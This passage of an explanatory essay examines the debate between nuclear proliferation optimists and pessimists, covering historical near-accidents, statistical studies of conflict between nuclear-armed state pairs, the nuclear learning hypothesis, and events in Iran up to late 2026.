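### Accidents that nobody planned for

Sagan bases his view of accidents on *Normal Accidents*, a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Nuclear forces on alert have both features. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched American military records to see how often near-accidents had happened, and found some of the worst during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

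At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. On 26 October officers there launched the tenth over the Pacific, in a test scheduled before the crisis that nobody had cancelled. No one seems to have considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch if it knew about the warheads. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside approval. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.

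On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already in their aircraft when an officer stopped them by driving towards them and flashing his headlights. Three days later, air defence headquarters received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A technician had put a training tape into the live radar system, and the operators realised this only when there was no explosion in Tampa.

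According to Sagan, commanders changed none of the relevant procedures at Vandenberg, Malmstrom or the radar station after the crisis. In November 1979 operators again mistook training data for a real attack, this time a massive Soviet one. He thinks organisations learn slowly from near misses because senior officers would rather blame an operator than admit a procedure is faulty. Operators know this and avoid reporting their mistakes.

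Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether an attack had destroyed it or the line had failed, so the air force kept a B-52 circling overhead to check. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs, and nobody had considered that it might crash near the station and set one off, which would have looked exactly like a Soviet attack. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

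The United States continued to make such mistakes. On 29 August 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with twelve cruise missiles that were being retired, and did not notice that six of them still had nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the usual guards, then flew to Barksdale in Louisiana the next day, where hours passed before anyone found the mistake. The air force had lost track of six nuclear weapons for about 36 hours. Several teams should have checked the missiles, but each could assume that an earlier team had done so, and the navigator inspected only the wing carrying the missiles without nuclear warheads. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the civilian and military heads of the air force in June 2008, after a second inquiry, into nuclear missile parts sent to Taiwan by mistake.

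None of these accidents set off a nuclear explosion or started a war. An optimist can fairly say that the safeguards worked, because something prevented disaster each time, even after several things had gone wrong. But what prevented it varied a great deal. At Thule the bombs were designed to withstand a crash, and that design prevented a nuclear explosion, while at Volk Field a man in a car stopped the planes from taking off.

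### Why newer arsenals could be worse

The American and Soviet governments had time to learn how to control their weapons. In the 1950s, when any attack would have come by bomber, they had hours to check a warning, and in the 1960s they still had about half an hour. India and Pakistan share a border, so they have had only minutes from the start. They cannot test a new weapon without an international outcry, which makes it harder to develop safer designs. Poorer states may also begin with cruder bombs. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors found that Iraq's design used so much uranium that one of them thought a rifle bullet might set it off.

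Secrecy and political unrest add to the danger. A government that denies having a nuclear programme cannot easily let independent inspectors examine it. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of China's weapons programme, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, approved the launch of a missile with a live nuclear warhead across 800 kilometres of Chinese territory. He knew the risk, but he wanted a public success to protect the programme from radicals. Waltz asked why the contenders in a civil war would use nuclear weapons, and at whom they would aim them. Sagan answers that the danger exists even if nobody aims one, since rival units might fight over a storage site or commanders might move warheads in a hurry.

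He found warning signs in South Asia too. In April 1988 an ammunition dump at Ojhri, near Rawalpindi, blew up, and some Pakistani officials feared that India had attacked. In May 1998, just before Pakistan's nuclear tests, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. The warning was false, and the officers may have invented it to make him go ahead with the tests. On 4 January 2001 India's top defence official visited a factory in Hyderabad that made Milan anti-tank missiles. The staff had left a display missile with a live warhead and connected circuits. When the manager touched the start button, the missile killed the quality control official.

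The Ojhri and Hyderabad accidents involved conventional weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear ones. Sagan also examined safeguards against such mistakes. The United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons for drug use and mental health problems, and each year it used to remove 2.5 to 5 per cent of those it had already approved. Neither India nor Pakistan had a similar programme in 2001, although Pakistan has since introduced one. The safety board for India's main weapons laboratory reported to the laboratory's own director.

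### Does a small arsenal solve the problem?

Jordan Seng, in *Less Is More* (1997), argued that pessimists had drawn the wrong lesson from the superpowers. A state with a few dozen warheads needs only a few people to look after them, and its leaders can choose and supervise those people personally. Because it can protect its weapons by hiding or moving them, it doesn't need to launch within minutes of a warning. It can therefore keep the warheads apart from the missiles and do without the complicated machinery that caused so much trouble in the American arsenal.

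David Karl had reached a similar view from Asian cases. In *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?* (1996), he tested the rival theories on the Sino-Soviet and Indo-Pakistani rivalries, which few scholars had studied. In an article later that year, he objected that pessimists generalized from the American and Soviet experience to all nuclear states. India and Pakistan had not built large forces on permanent alert, and India's civilians kept its generals out of nuclear decisions.

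A rough calculation shows how much a smaller arsenal could reduce the risk of a wrongful launch. Suppose a crew that can fire a weapon on its own has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing so wrongly. The chance of at least one wrongful launch over 50 years is about 39 per cent with 100 such crews and about 2.5 per cent with five. But this advantage depends on the small state being as careful as the large one. If each of the five crews is ten times as likely to make the mistake, because it has less time and poorer equipment, the chance rises to about 22 per cent. Sagan gives a similar answer to the small-arsenal argument. He thinks the risk depends on how a force works and how quickly its operators must react, rather than on how many warheads it has.

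Waltz replied that fear disciplines military organisations as well as presidents, because officers do not want to die after one of their own warheads goes off by mistake or provokes an enemy. He added that relations between the nuclear-armed states were at their worst when their forces were new, crude and presumably hard to control, yet the states coped. Fear probably does make people careful about the dangers they can see, but it helps less with a wiring fault or a test tape that nobody expected to find in the machine. In the Vandenberg and Thule cases, people were following procedures introduced for good reasons.

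India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile on 9 March 2022 is a useful test of these replies. The unarmed missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan at more than twice the speed of sound and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes, and nobody died. India did not comment publicly until 11 March, a day after Pakistan had revealed the incident, and then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures. The air force later told a court that the missiles' connectors had still been attached to the launcher's junction box, an error much like the one in Hyderabad 21 years earlier.

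India's accidental launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan is a problem for Waltz's argument, because India had strong incentives not to fire at a nuclear-armed neighbour. It is less of a problem for Seng and Karl, who wrote about nuclear weapons, because BrahMos is a conventional missile and a crew cannot fire a nuclear warhead stored elsewhere. But separate storage in India would not have stopped Pakistan from mistaking the missile for the start of an attack. Pakistan did not respond with force, which may be evidence that fear makes governments cautious, although it helped that the two countries were not in a crisis and that a single missile without a warhead did little damage. A similar launch during the fighting of May 2025 would have been much harder to explain as an accident.

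Michael Krepon wrote on Arms Control Wonk in 2009 that the debate was unfair to Waltz because Sagan only has to be right once. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) argues more carefully that a theory can predict correctly more often than its rival and still be a poor guide to policy if its few failures are nuclear wars. This is a good reason not to encourage the spread of the bomb, but it doesn't tell us how likely an accident is. Pessimists can also go on predicting a disaster for a very long time without being refuted, since they need only one to be right.

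Sagan thinks small arsenals with warheads stored separately are safer, and he wanted the United States and Russia to copy them. He disagrees with Seng and Karl mainly about whether newer nuclear-armed states will keep their arsenals that way. So far, several have been moving away from this arrangement. India has adopted missile canisters and submarine patrols, China has recently loaded missiles into silos, Pakistan has developed short-range battlefield weapons, and North Korean law provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attacks the country's command system.

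These changes remove some of the safety that Seng and Karl described. Even a government that keeps its warheads in storage in peacetime would have reason to take them out in a crisis. Indian officials believe that Pakistan began preparing some of its nuclear forces during the fighting at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after its first tests.

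## Do nuclear-armed states fight each other less often?

Waltz and Sagan argued mostly from individual cases, and each could usually explain away the other's. In the 2000s, other political scientists used lists of wars and lesser clashes to check whether two states that both have the bomb fight less often than other pairs do. These studies test Waltz's claim about war better than Sagan's about accidents, because a weapon can come close to detonating in storage without any dispute between states.

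### Pairs of states, year by year

Most of the studies use the **dyad-year**, one pair of states in one calendar year, as their unit of observation. India and Pakistan in 1999 are one observation, and Botswana and Costa Rica in 1999 are another. Researchers record whether each pair had a war that year, usually defined by a threshold of 1,000 deaths, or a militarized dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force upwards.

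Raw rates of conflict would mislead, because nuclear-armed states differ from others in many ways. Russia and China share a long border and have large armies, while Botswana and Costa Rica could hardly fight each other. Researchers therefore control for other causes of conflict. These usually include the distance between the two capitals, relative power (calculated from population, industry and military strength), alliances, trade, and how democratic the two governments are. Many researchers also include the number of years since the pair last clashed. They then use logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of war while the others stay the same. If having the bomb on both sides had a multiplier of 0.5, it would halve the odds.

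Wars are so rare that these datasets consist almost entirely of peace. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, compiled one covering 167 countries from 1954 to 2010, and 99.5 per cent of its 566,221 dyad-years had no militarized dispute. They scored the conflict in each year from 0 to 6, according to how hostile the two states were and how many soldiers died:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Years observed | Average score |
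|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has the bomb | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| Only one state has it | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states have it | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan | 1 | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States and Soviet Union or Russia | 1 | 57 | 1.00 |
| Britain and France | 1 | 51 | 0.00 |

On these figures, nuclear-armed states clash with each other far more often than other pairs of states do, but a few rivalries account for most of the conflict. Of the 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states, 25 had no conflict. India and Pakistan account for 2 per cent of the years in the data but more than a quarter of the total conflict score, and the five most hostile pairs account for over four fifths. To learn how the bomb affects conflict, researchers have to estimate how these rivals would have behaved without it.

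### Where the 2.7 million came from

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found support for both optimists and pessimists. When only one state in a pair had the bomb, disputes and wars were both more likely, which fits Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's worry about mixed pairs. When both had it, his estimates implied that war was about 2.7 million times less likely.

No historical data could support an estimate that the odds of war are 2.7 million times lower when both states have the bomb. Rauchhaus's data contain 805 dyad-years in which both states had the bomb, with no wars, and 454,814 others, with 62 wars. Statisticians call this pattern **separation**, meaning that one group has no cases of the event under study. Logistic regression finds the multiplier on the odds of war that makes the observed record most probable. With no wars among nuclear dyads, one tenth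 fits better than one half, and one thousandth fits better still. The best fit is zero, which the computer can approach but never reach. It stops when another step would hardly improve the fit and reports the logarithm it has reached, in this case about −14.8, which gives a multiplier of one in 2.7 million. A different stopping rule could have given one in a thousand or one in a billion.

The absence of war in those 805 years is weak evidence that nuclear-armed states fight each other less often. If nuclear pairs had gone to war at the same rate as all the others, they would have fought about 0.11 wars in that time, so there was a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. The absence of war would be surprising by the usual 5 per cent standard only if these pairs, even without the bomb, had been at least 27 times as likely to go to war as the average non-nuclear pair. That is plausible for the United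 States and the Soviet Union, but not for Britain and France.

When Bell and Miller (2013) replicated Rauchhaus's study, they attributed its estimate to a computational error. They reanalyzed the data with methods they considered more appropriate, and took account of how much each pair of states had fought before both had the bomb. Bell and Miller (2015) reported that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less likely to have smaller clashes. They noted that most nuclear-armed states are far apart, and that even a conventional war between great powers would be terribly destructive. They left open the possibility that the bomb deters some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

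With so few years of data, a careful study could find no significant effect even if the bomb prevented most wars between rivals. The answer also depends on how the researcher deals with separation, the statistical problem that arises when one group has no wars at all. A standard correction, devised by the statistician David Firth, in the simplest case adds half an observation to each of the four groups (war or peace, with or without the bomb on both sides). Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, applied this to Rauchhaus's figures. The correction gives nuclear dyads half a war in 806 years, which is a higher rate than the 62.5 wars in about 455,000 years for other dyads. Nuclear dyads therefore look about four and a half times more likely to go to war (six times in Beiser-McGrath's calculation, which uses rounded rates), although the data contain no war between them.

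Rainey, who had access to Bell and Miller's data, showed in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016) that the same correction often adds too much information of its own and makes estimates look more precise than they are. Beiser-McGrath prefers a correction that assumes at the start that an effect is as likely to be positive as negative. This keeps the estimate in the same direction as the data, but the estimate can still depend more on that assumption than on the wars. A single disputed case can matter just as much. If a researcher counts the 1999 fighting at Kargil as a war, nuclear pairs have fought one war in 805 years, which is nine times the rate for other pairs.

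### Does the bomb change which disputes states have?

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but no more war, when only one state in a pair had the bomb. The extra disputes seemed to come from states that had widened their interests after getting the bomb and quarrelled with countries they had not fought before. The data did not fit the more obvious explanation, that a nuclear-armed state can use its weapons as a shield and provoke stronger neighbours it once feared. They therefore predicted that a nuclear-armed Iran would get into disputes with new opponents around the Gulf, but would not clash more with Israel, the United States or old enemies such as Iraq.

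In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) compared how often pairs of states got into disputes, adjusting for the fact that states in dangerous neighbourhoods are more likely to want the bomb. They found that having the bomb had little overall effect on disputes but some effect on a state's standing, with other countries more likely to give nuclear-armed states diplomatic recognition. FORRT's online catalogue of replications reports that another team reran the original code in 2020 and got an identical result for recognition. The rerun confirms the calculation, but it cannot show that the bomb caused the recognition, since powerful countries tend to have both.

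In *Winning with the Bomb*, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) studied only international crises since 1945. They found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to get their way against opponents without the bomb, and that such crises were shorter. The advantage disappeared when the opponent also had the bomb, which fits Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons cancel each other out. But their sample leaves out disputes that one side dropped before they became crises, and fear of the bomb may matter most in those disputes. Scholars also disagree about the advantage itself. Bell and Miller cite work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear weapons bring little benefit to states trying to coerce others.

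### Does safety from nuclear war encourage smaller wars?

Waltz expected nuclear weapons to discourage fighting at every level, because any clash might escalate. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that they might instead encourage smaller wars. "[S]tability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance," he wrote. If both sides have a second-strike capability and neither would dare to start a nuclear war, each can fight a conventional war without much fear that it will turn nuclear. This became known as the **stability–instability paradox**. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart had made the same point in 1956. The paradox worried American strategists during the Cold War, who thought the Soviet Union might feel free to invade Western Europe. The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that the danger was so great, because an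 attacker could never be sure the fighting would stay under control.

Rauchhaus's results appeared to confirm the stability-instability paradox, since pairs of nuclear-armed states had very few wars but took more risks in smaller disputes. Bell and Miller found that the difference in smaller disputes disappeared once they accounted for conflict that predated the weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had been fighting for decades before either built a weapon.

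Neither test measured how secure the nuclear balance was, which is central to Snyder's claim. Matthew Kroenig and Robert Trager tried to do so in an unpublished draft, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2015), which first uses a formal model to explain why an insecure balance might keep the peace. Suppose that winning a disputed territory is worth 1 to a government, that fighting for it conventionally is worth 0.5 after accounting for the harm of fighting and the chance of defeat, and that a failed nuclear first strike is worth −20. If a first strike has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, it is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the government would rather fight conventionally. If the chance is 99 per cent, the strike is worth 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, and the government would rather use nuclear weapons. Its opponent can see this and would want to fire first. Both know that a conventional war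 would become nuclear, so both avoid starting one. When neither side can disarm the other, they no longer fear this escalation, and a conventional war becomes possible.

They then examined 624 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) from 1950 to 1992 in which both states had the bomb. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarized dispute in 10 per cent of years and unstable pairs in 4 per cent. After adding controls, they estimated that moving from instability to stability made a dispute roughly ten times as likely. The link remained under stricter definitions of stability, including one that also required neither state to own three quarters of the pair's warheads.

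The estimate of a tenfold increase is very uncertain. The estimated yearly chance of a dispute between an average pair rises from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, but plausible values run from almost zero to 0.4 per cent for the first figure and from almost zero to 3.4 per cent for the second. The sample contains only 46 disputes. Causation may also run the other way, because states that expect trouble with each other have more reason to build missiles that can reach each other. Kroenig and Trager tried to rule this out by dropping the two most obvious rivalries, the United States against the Soviet Union and India against Pakistan, and the result held. But the remaining data still included China's disputes with both superpowers, and China had good reason to want missiles that could reach them.

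Kroenig and Trager acknowledge a further difficulty with the theory. In a model by the game theorist Robert Powell, the *risk* of nuclear war encourages small conflicts. A country with a stronger army may hold back because using its full strength could lead to a nuclear exchange, so its weaker opponent can start a limited fight that it would otherwise have been too frightened to start. Powell thought Pakistan was in this position in Kashmir. Small wars between nuclear-armed states could therefore happen because each side feels safe or because each side feels that the danger is real, and we cannot tell which by counting disputes. More secure arsenals would make the problem worse if Snyder is right, but might help if Powell is.

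### Building an India and Pakistan without the bomb

Bailo and Goldsmith objected to comparing nuclear rivals with every other pair of states in the world. Relations between Russia and Rwanda don't show how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons, and hundreds of thousands of peaceful years between such pairs make the ordinary world look far calmer than any real rivalry. They instead used **synthetic control**, which combines several pairs that never both had the bomb into an artificial pair whose record of conflict matches the real pair's up to the year when both states in the real pair had nuclear weapons. The artificial pair's later record is an estimate of what would have happened without nuclear weapons.

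The artificial India–Pakistan pair was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, and 11 per cent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. Its conflict score followed the real pair's reasonably well until 1990, the study's date for Pakistan's bomb. After that the real pair's score jumped while the artificial pair's hardly changed, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. But the scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same score for fatalities, so it gives better evidence that clashes became more frequent than that they became worse.

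China and India showed no such jump after 1988, the year Bailo and Goldsmith give for the start of India's arsenal. Conflict stayed close to zero in both the real pair and the artificial one. After 2006, North Korea and the United States had less conflict than their artificial counterpart, although the data ended in 2010, only four years later. Bailo and Goldsmith concluded that the paradox fitted one case out of three.

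They also tested a narrower version of the theory, based on Powell's work, which predicts more conflict when the weaker state cares more about the dispute than the stronger one does. India and Pakistan fit this description, and they did clash more. China and India did not care enough about their border for the theory to apply. North Korea also fits, since its government's survival is at stake, but it did not see the extra conflict. Matching pairs of states on past conflict can also mislead if the comparison pairs later change for unrelated reasons. Egypt and Israel, who make up more than half of the artificial India-Pakistan pair used for comparison, signed a peace treaty in 1979, so part of the gap after 1990 may reflect that peace rather than Pakistan's bomb.

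### Few pairs, and not random ones

Nine nuclear-armed states form only 36 pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44, apparently including eight with South Africa from before it dismantled its weapons. Many of these pairs are allies or have nothing to fight about. Each year of a rivalry also depends heavily on the year before, so 57 years of Soviet-American relations provide far fewer than 57 separate tests. Better software cannot make up for having so few independent cases. If two more rivals got the bomb tomorrow, their record would take decades to change the estimates much.

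The states that got the bomb were also unusual before they had it. Some wanted it because they were in danger, which makes nuclear weapons look more dangerous than they are. Others were great powers with strong reasons to avoid fighting one another, which makes the weapons look safer. According to a research summary published by the Rising Powers Initiative, a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons, then drops sharply once it has them, though not below the risk for states that never tried to get them. Comparing the last years of a weapons programme with the first years of an arsenal therefore makes the bomb look very protective, although much of the drop in risk may only be the end of a danger that the programme created.

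Most studies also record whether a state has the bomb, but not how it deploys its weapons or, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz has objected, how long it has had them. And they look for clashes between two governments' own forces. In Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine, nuclear-armed states armed or backed their rivals' opponents, and much of that violence is not recorded as conflict between nuclear-armed states. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that overlooking such indirect conflicts explains why research on nuclear weapons and war has produced such mixed results.

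No study can estimate the likelihood of nuclear war from these data, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought one. Even if we knew that the bomb had halved the number of conventional wars, we could not say whether that benefit outweighed the added nuclear danger without knowing how large the danger was. The dispute records are a poor guide to it, because on Bailo and Goldsmith's scale a threat to use nuclear weapons scores no higher than a border skirmish in which nobody dies.

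## Are the first years after getting the bomb the most dangerous?

Most statistical studies treat an arsenal in its second year the same as one in its fiftieth. According to the **nuclear learning** hypothesis, they shouldn't, because states and their rivals grow more cautious as they gain experience with nuclear weapons. If so, pessimists are right about the first years after a state gets the bomb and optimists are right about the later ones. The danger would also depend less on how many states have the bomb than on how many got it recently. Nine nuclear-armed states with decades of experience might be safer than six that included three new ones.

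The idea owes much to the American political scientist Joseph Nye. His *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) examined the understanding the superpowers had come to share since the 1950s about the weapons' destructive power, their control, their spread, the stability of the arms race and the forces that deterrence requires. Nye distinguished between finding a better way to reach an old goal and changing the goal itself. The Soviet Union changed its goal on proliferation. It helped China towards a bomb in the 1950s, then withdrew the help, and by 1968 was co-sponsoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States.

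### How governments might become more careful

A government that has just got the bomb may expect too much from it. Michael Cohen argues in *How nuclear proliferation causes conflict* (2016) that leaders of nuclear-armed states have tended to turn to conventional aggression, and that experience with the weapons then moderates them. He calls his position "optimistic pessimism" because he thinks proliferation is dangerous, but only for a time.

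*When Proliferation Causes Peace* deals with the psychology of nuclear crises, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is the best example of a leader who took risks with nuclear weapons and then became more cautious. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. They stayed, and he let the deadline pass. He repeated the demand in 1961, and in 1962 he put nuclear missiles in Cuba. After the Cuban crisis he issued no more ultimatums over Berlin, accepted a direct communications link with Washington and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He had learned that nuclear threats did not get him Berlin, and he had been badly frightened, but it is hard to separate the two influences. The Soviet Union had also tested its first bomb nine years before the Berlin ultimatum, so the case fits better if we count from when it had missiles that could reach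 its rivals.

When a state first gets the bomb, its opponents do not know which of its interests it would defend with nuclear threats, and it does not know how much they will tolerate. Years of small clashes give each side a better idea. American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea throughout the 1960s, sometimes colliding, until the two governments agreed on rules of conduct in 1972.

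Cohen also uses the hypothesis to answer Sagan. An accident is most likely to lead to war if it happens during a crisis, and Cohen blames the most dangerous accidents on leaders who challenged their rivals after getting the bomb. The false alarms of October 1962, for example, happened while American forces were on alert because of Khrushchev's missiles. If leaders stop making such challenges over time, the worst accidents should become rarer too. This is a good point about crises, but it doesn't address false warnings in calm times, like the American one in 1979.

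### More disputes answered with force, then fewer

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Horowitz (2009) used several statistical models and a set of historical cases to test whether the length of time a state had possessed nuclear weapons affected how often militarized disputes were reciprocated. A dispute is reciprocated if the challenged state answers with its own threat, display or use of force. Many challenges get no such answer and go no further, so reciprocation is a rough sign that a dispute could escalate.

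Getting the bomb made states significantly more likely to reciprocate when others challenged them, and made others significantly more likely to reciprocate the new nuclear state's challenges, but the effect reversed over time.

When a state answers force with force more often after getting the bomb, it seems to feel safer. Its rivals apparently are not intimidated, perhaps because they doubt it would use nuclear weapons over a small dispute, or because they want to show early that the bomb will not win it concessions. With experience, the state may choose its disputes better, and others may learn which ones it cares about.

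Some invented numbers illustrate a reversal in a model of this kind. Suppose a new arsenal raises the odds of reciprocation by half, and each year of experience lowers them by 3 per cent. After 13 years the arsenal makes no difference (1.5 × 0.97¹³ is about 1), and after 40 years the odds are less than half what they would be without the bomb. A study that averaged over the whole period might find no increase. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, published by Political Violence at Glance, found that nuclear-armed states are on average no more likely than others to start militarized disputes, and less likely to be involved in them. That is evidence against the view that the bomb makes states bolder in general, but the average could hide an early increase.

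Horowitz's result has a weakness that better models would not remove. When he published it, only the United States, Russia, Britain and France had possessed nuclear weapons for more than 45 years. Their later years with the bomb coincided with the end of the Cold War, when they had fewer enemies. Bell and Miller's finding that states widen their interests after getting the bomb also suggests a different explanation for the early years. A state that takes on unfamiliar opponents may meet more resistance because neither side knows the other yet.

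### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Less than five years after its first nuclear test, China fought the Soviet Union over disputed islands in the Ussuri River, which formed part of their border. It was probably the first open battle between the armies of two nuclear-armed states. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island called Zhenbao in Chinese and Damansky in Russian, killing about 30. The Soviets fought back on 15 March with tanks and rocket artillery. The Soviet Union counted 58 dead in all, and China's losses remain in dispute. When the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders that month, a Chinese operator refused to put him through.

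In August, a few days after another clash on the Central Asian part of the border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The director of the CIA told journalists that Moscow was sounding out other governments too, and the Chinese leaders appear to have taken the danger more seriously after that. Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened on 20 October. But China's leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Most of them left Beijing, and the army put its small nuclear force on alert.

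Pessimists can fairly point out that newly nuclear China attacked the far stronger Soviet Union over an uninhabited island, and that the Soviets at least talked about bombing China's arsenal. We don't know whether the Soviet leaders meant it. Optimists would say that China had only a few dozen warheads and no missile that could reach Moscow, yet the Soviet Union held back and the two governments were negotiating within eight months.

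China's boldness is harder to blame on the bomb. China had no nuclear weapons when it fought the United States in Korea in 1950 or India in 1962. By 1969 the Soviet Union had been moving divisions to the Chinese border for several years and had just invaded Czechoslovakia, so Mao Zedong had non-nuclear reasons to make a show of force. Any lesson the two governments learned from the 1969 fighting was limited. They avoided further battles on that scale but kept huge armies on the border into the 1980s.

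### The danger before the first weapon

American officials had also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it without provocation, but were willing to reconsider if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

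Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of what it wants from a rival each year, and expects to get only 30 per cent once the rival has the bomb. Each year of delay is then worth 40 per cent of what it wants in a year. A strike that delays the bomb by three years is worth 120 per cent, and looks attractive if the government expects to lose less than that by attacking. The rival could promise never to exploit its new strength, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it had the bomb.

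Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012) argue similarly in *Conventional Wisdom?* that a weapons programme takes years to finish, which gives opponents both a reason and an opportunity to settle old grievances by force. They tested this on conflicts between 1945 and 2001 and found the pattern mentioned earlier, in which the risk of attack rises until a state has the bomb and then drops. The rise was especially large where territory was at stake.

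Horowitz found more trouble just after a state gets the bomb, but he looked at what happened after a challenge had begun, while Sobek and his colleagues counted how often states came under attack. Both findings could be right, because a new nuclear-armed state could face fewer attacks and still have more disputes in which both sides use or threaten force. On this evidence, a state is in most danger shortly before it gets the bomb. The years just after may be more dangerous for everyone else, because any fighting then involves a nuclear-armed state.

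Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, a French-built reactor that was not yet operating, was an unusually clean example of a preventive strike. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate. But *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that the attack made Saddam Hussein's government commit to a weapons programme, which it then pursued in secret. A strike can delay a weapons programme by less than it seems to, since the target may work harder afterwards.

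### Iran since June 2025

Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. This could yield up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it to about 90 per cent and managed to build the weapons. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States joined in, and within 12 days they had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

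Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had planned to visit another plant, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing started. Iran had declared it only the day before. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The attack therefore set back Iran's production of enriched uranium but made outsiders much less sure of what Iran still had.

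The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Reports conflict on whether they also struck nuclear sites again. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) mentions no major strikes on the sites since June 2025, but the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that American and Israeli forces had hit nuclear facilities again. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June did not end the conflict. The June agreement unravelled over the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States is blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 4 December President Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had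 formed a government.

As of early December 2026, Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and there is no verified evidence that it has used the absence of inspectors to build one. But the IAEA has been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. In the latest quarter, its inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran says it will keep them out of the bombed sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions.

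Iran's policy on the bomb is also less settled than it was. Officials used to cite a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by Khamenei, who is dead. Shafaq News' *Iranian general* quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying in November that the doctrine had not changed "for now". He acknowledged that those who want to change it have strong arguments, chiefly that the present policy failed to protect the country's nuclear facilities. Members of parliament have registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Kommersant, the head of parliament's national security committee told reporters that members could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave. Supporters of a bomb can also point to North Korea, whose nuclear sites nobody has attacked since its first nuclear test.

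Cohen argued in 2016 that the few preventive strikes on nuclear facilities would have happened even without a nuclear programme, and that they had not escalated. A reply, *Nuclear proliferation, preventive strikes, and the optimist-pessimist divide* (2017), found that some of his arguments needed further scrutiny, and events in Iran have since made his claim about strikes much harder to defend. Israel and the United States aimed the June 2025 campaign at Iran's nuclear programme, and a much longer war followed eight months later. Cohen could still say, probably correctly, that Israel and Iran were already bitter enemies and had attacked each other directly in 2024, but Israel also had less reason to wait once Iran was close to having enough material for a bomb.

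### Caution without learning

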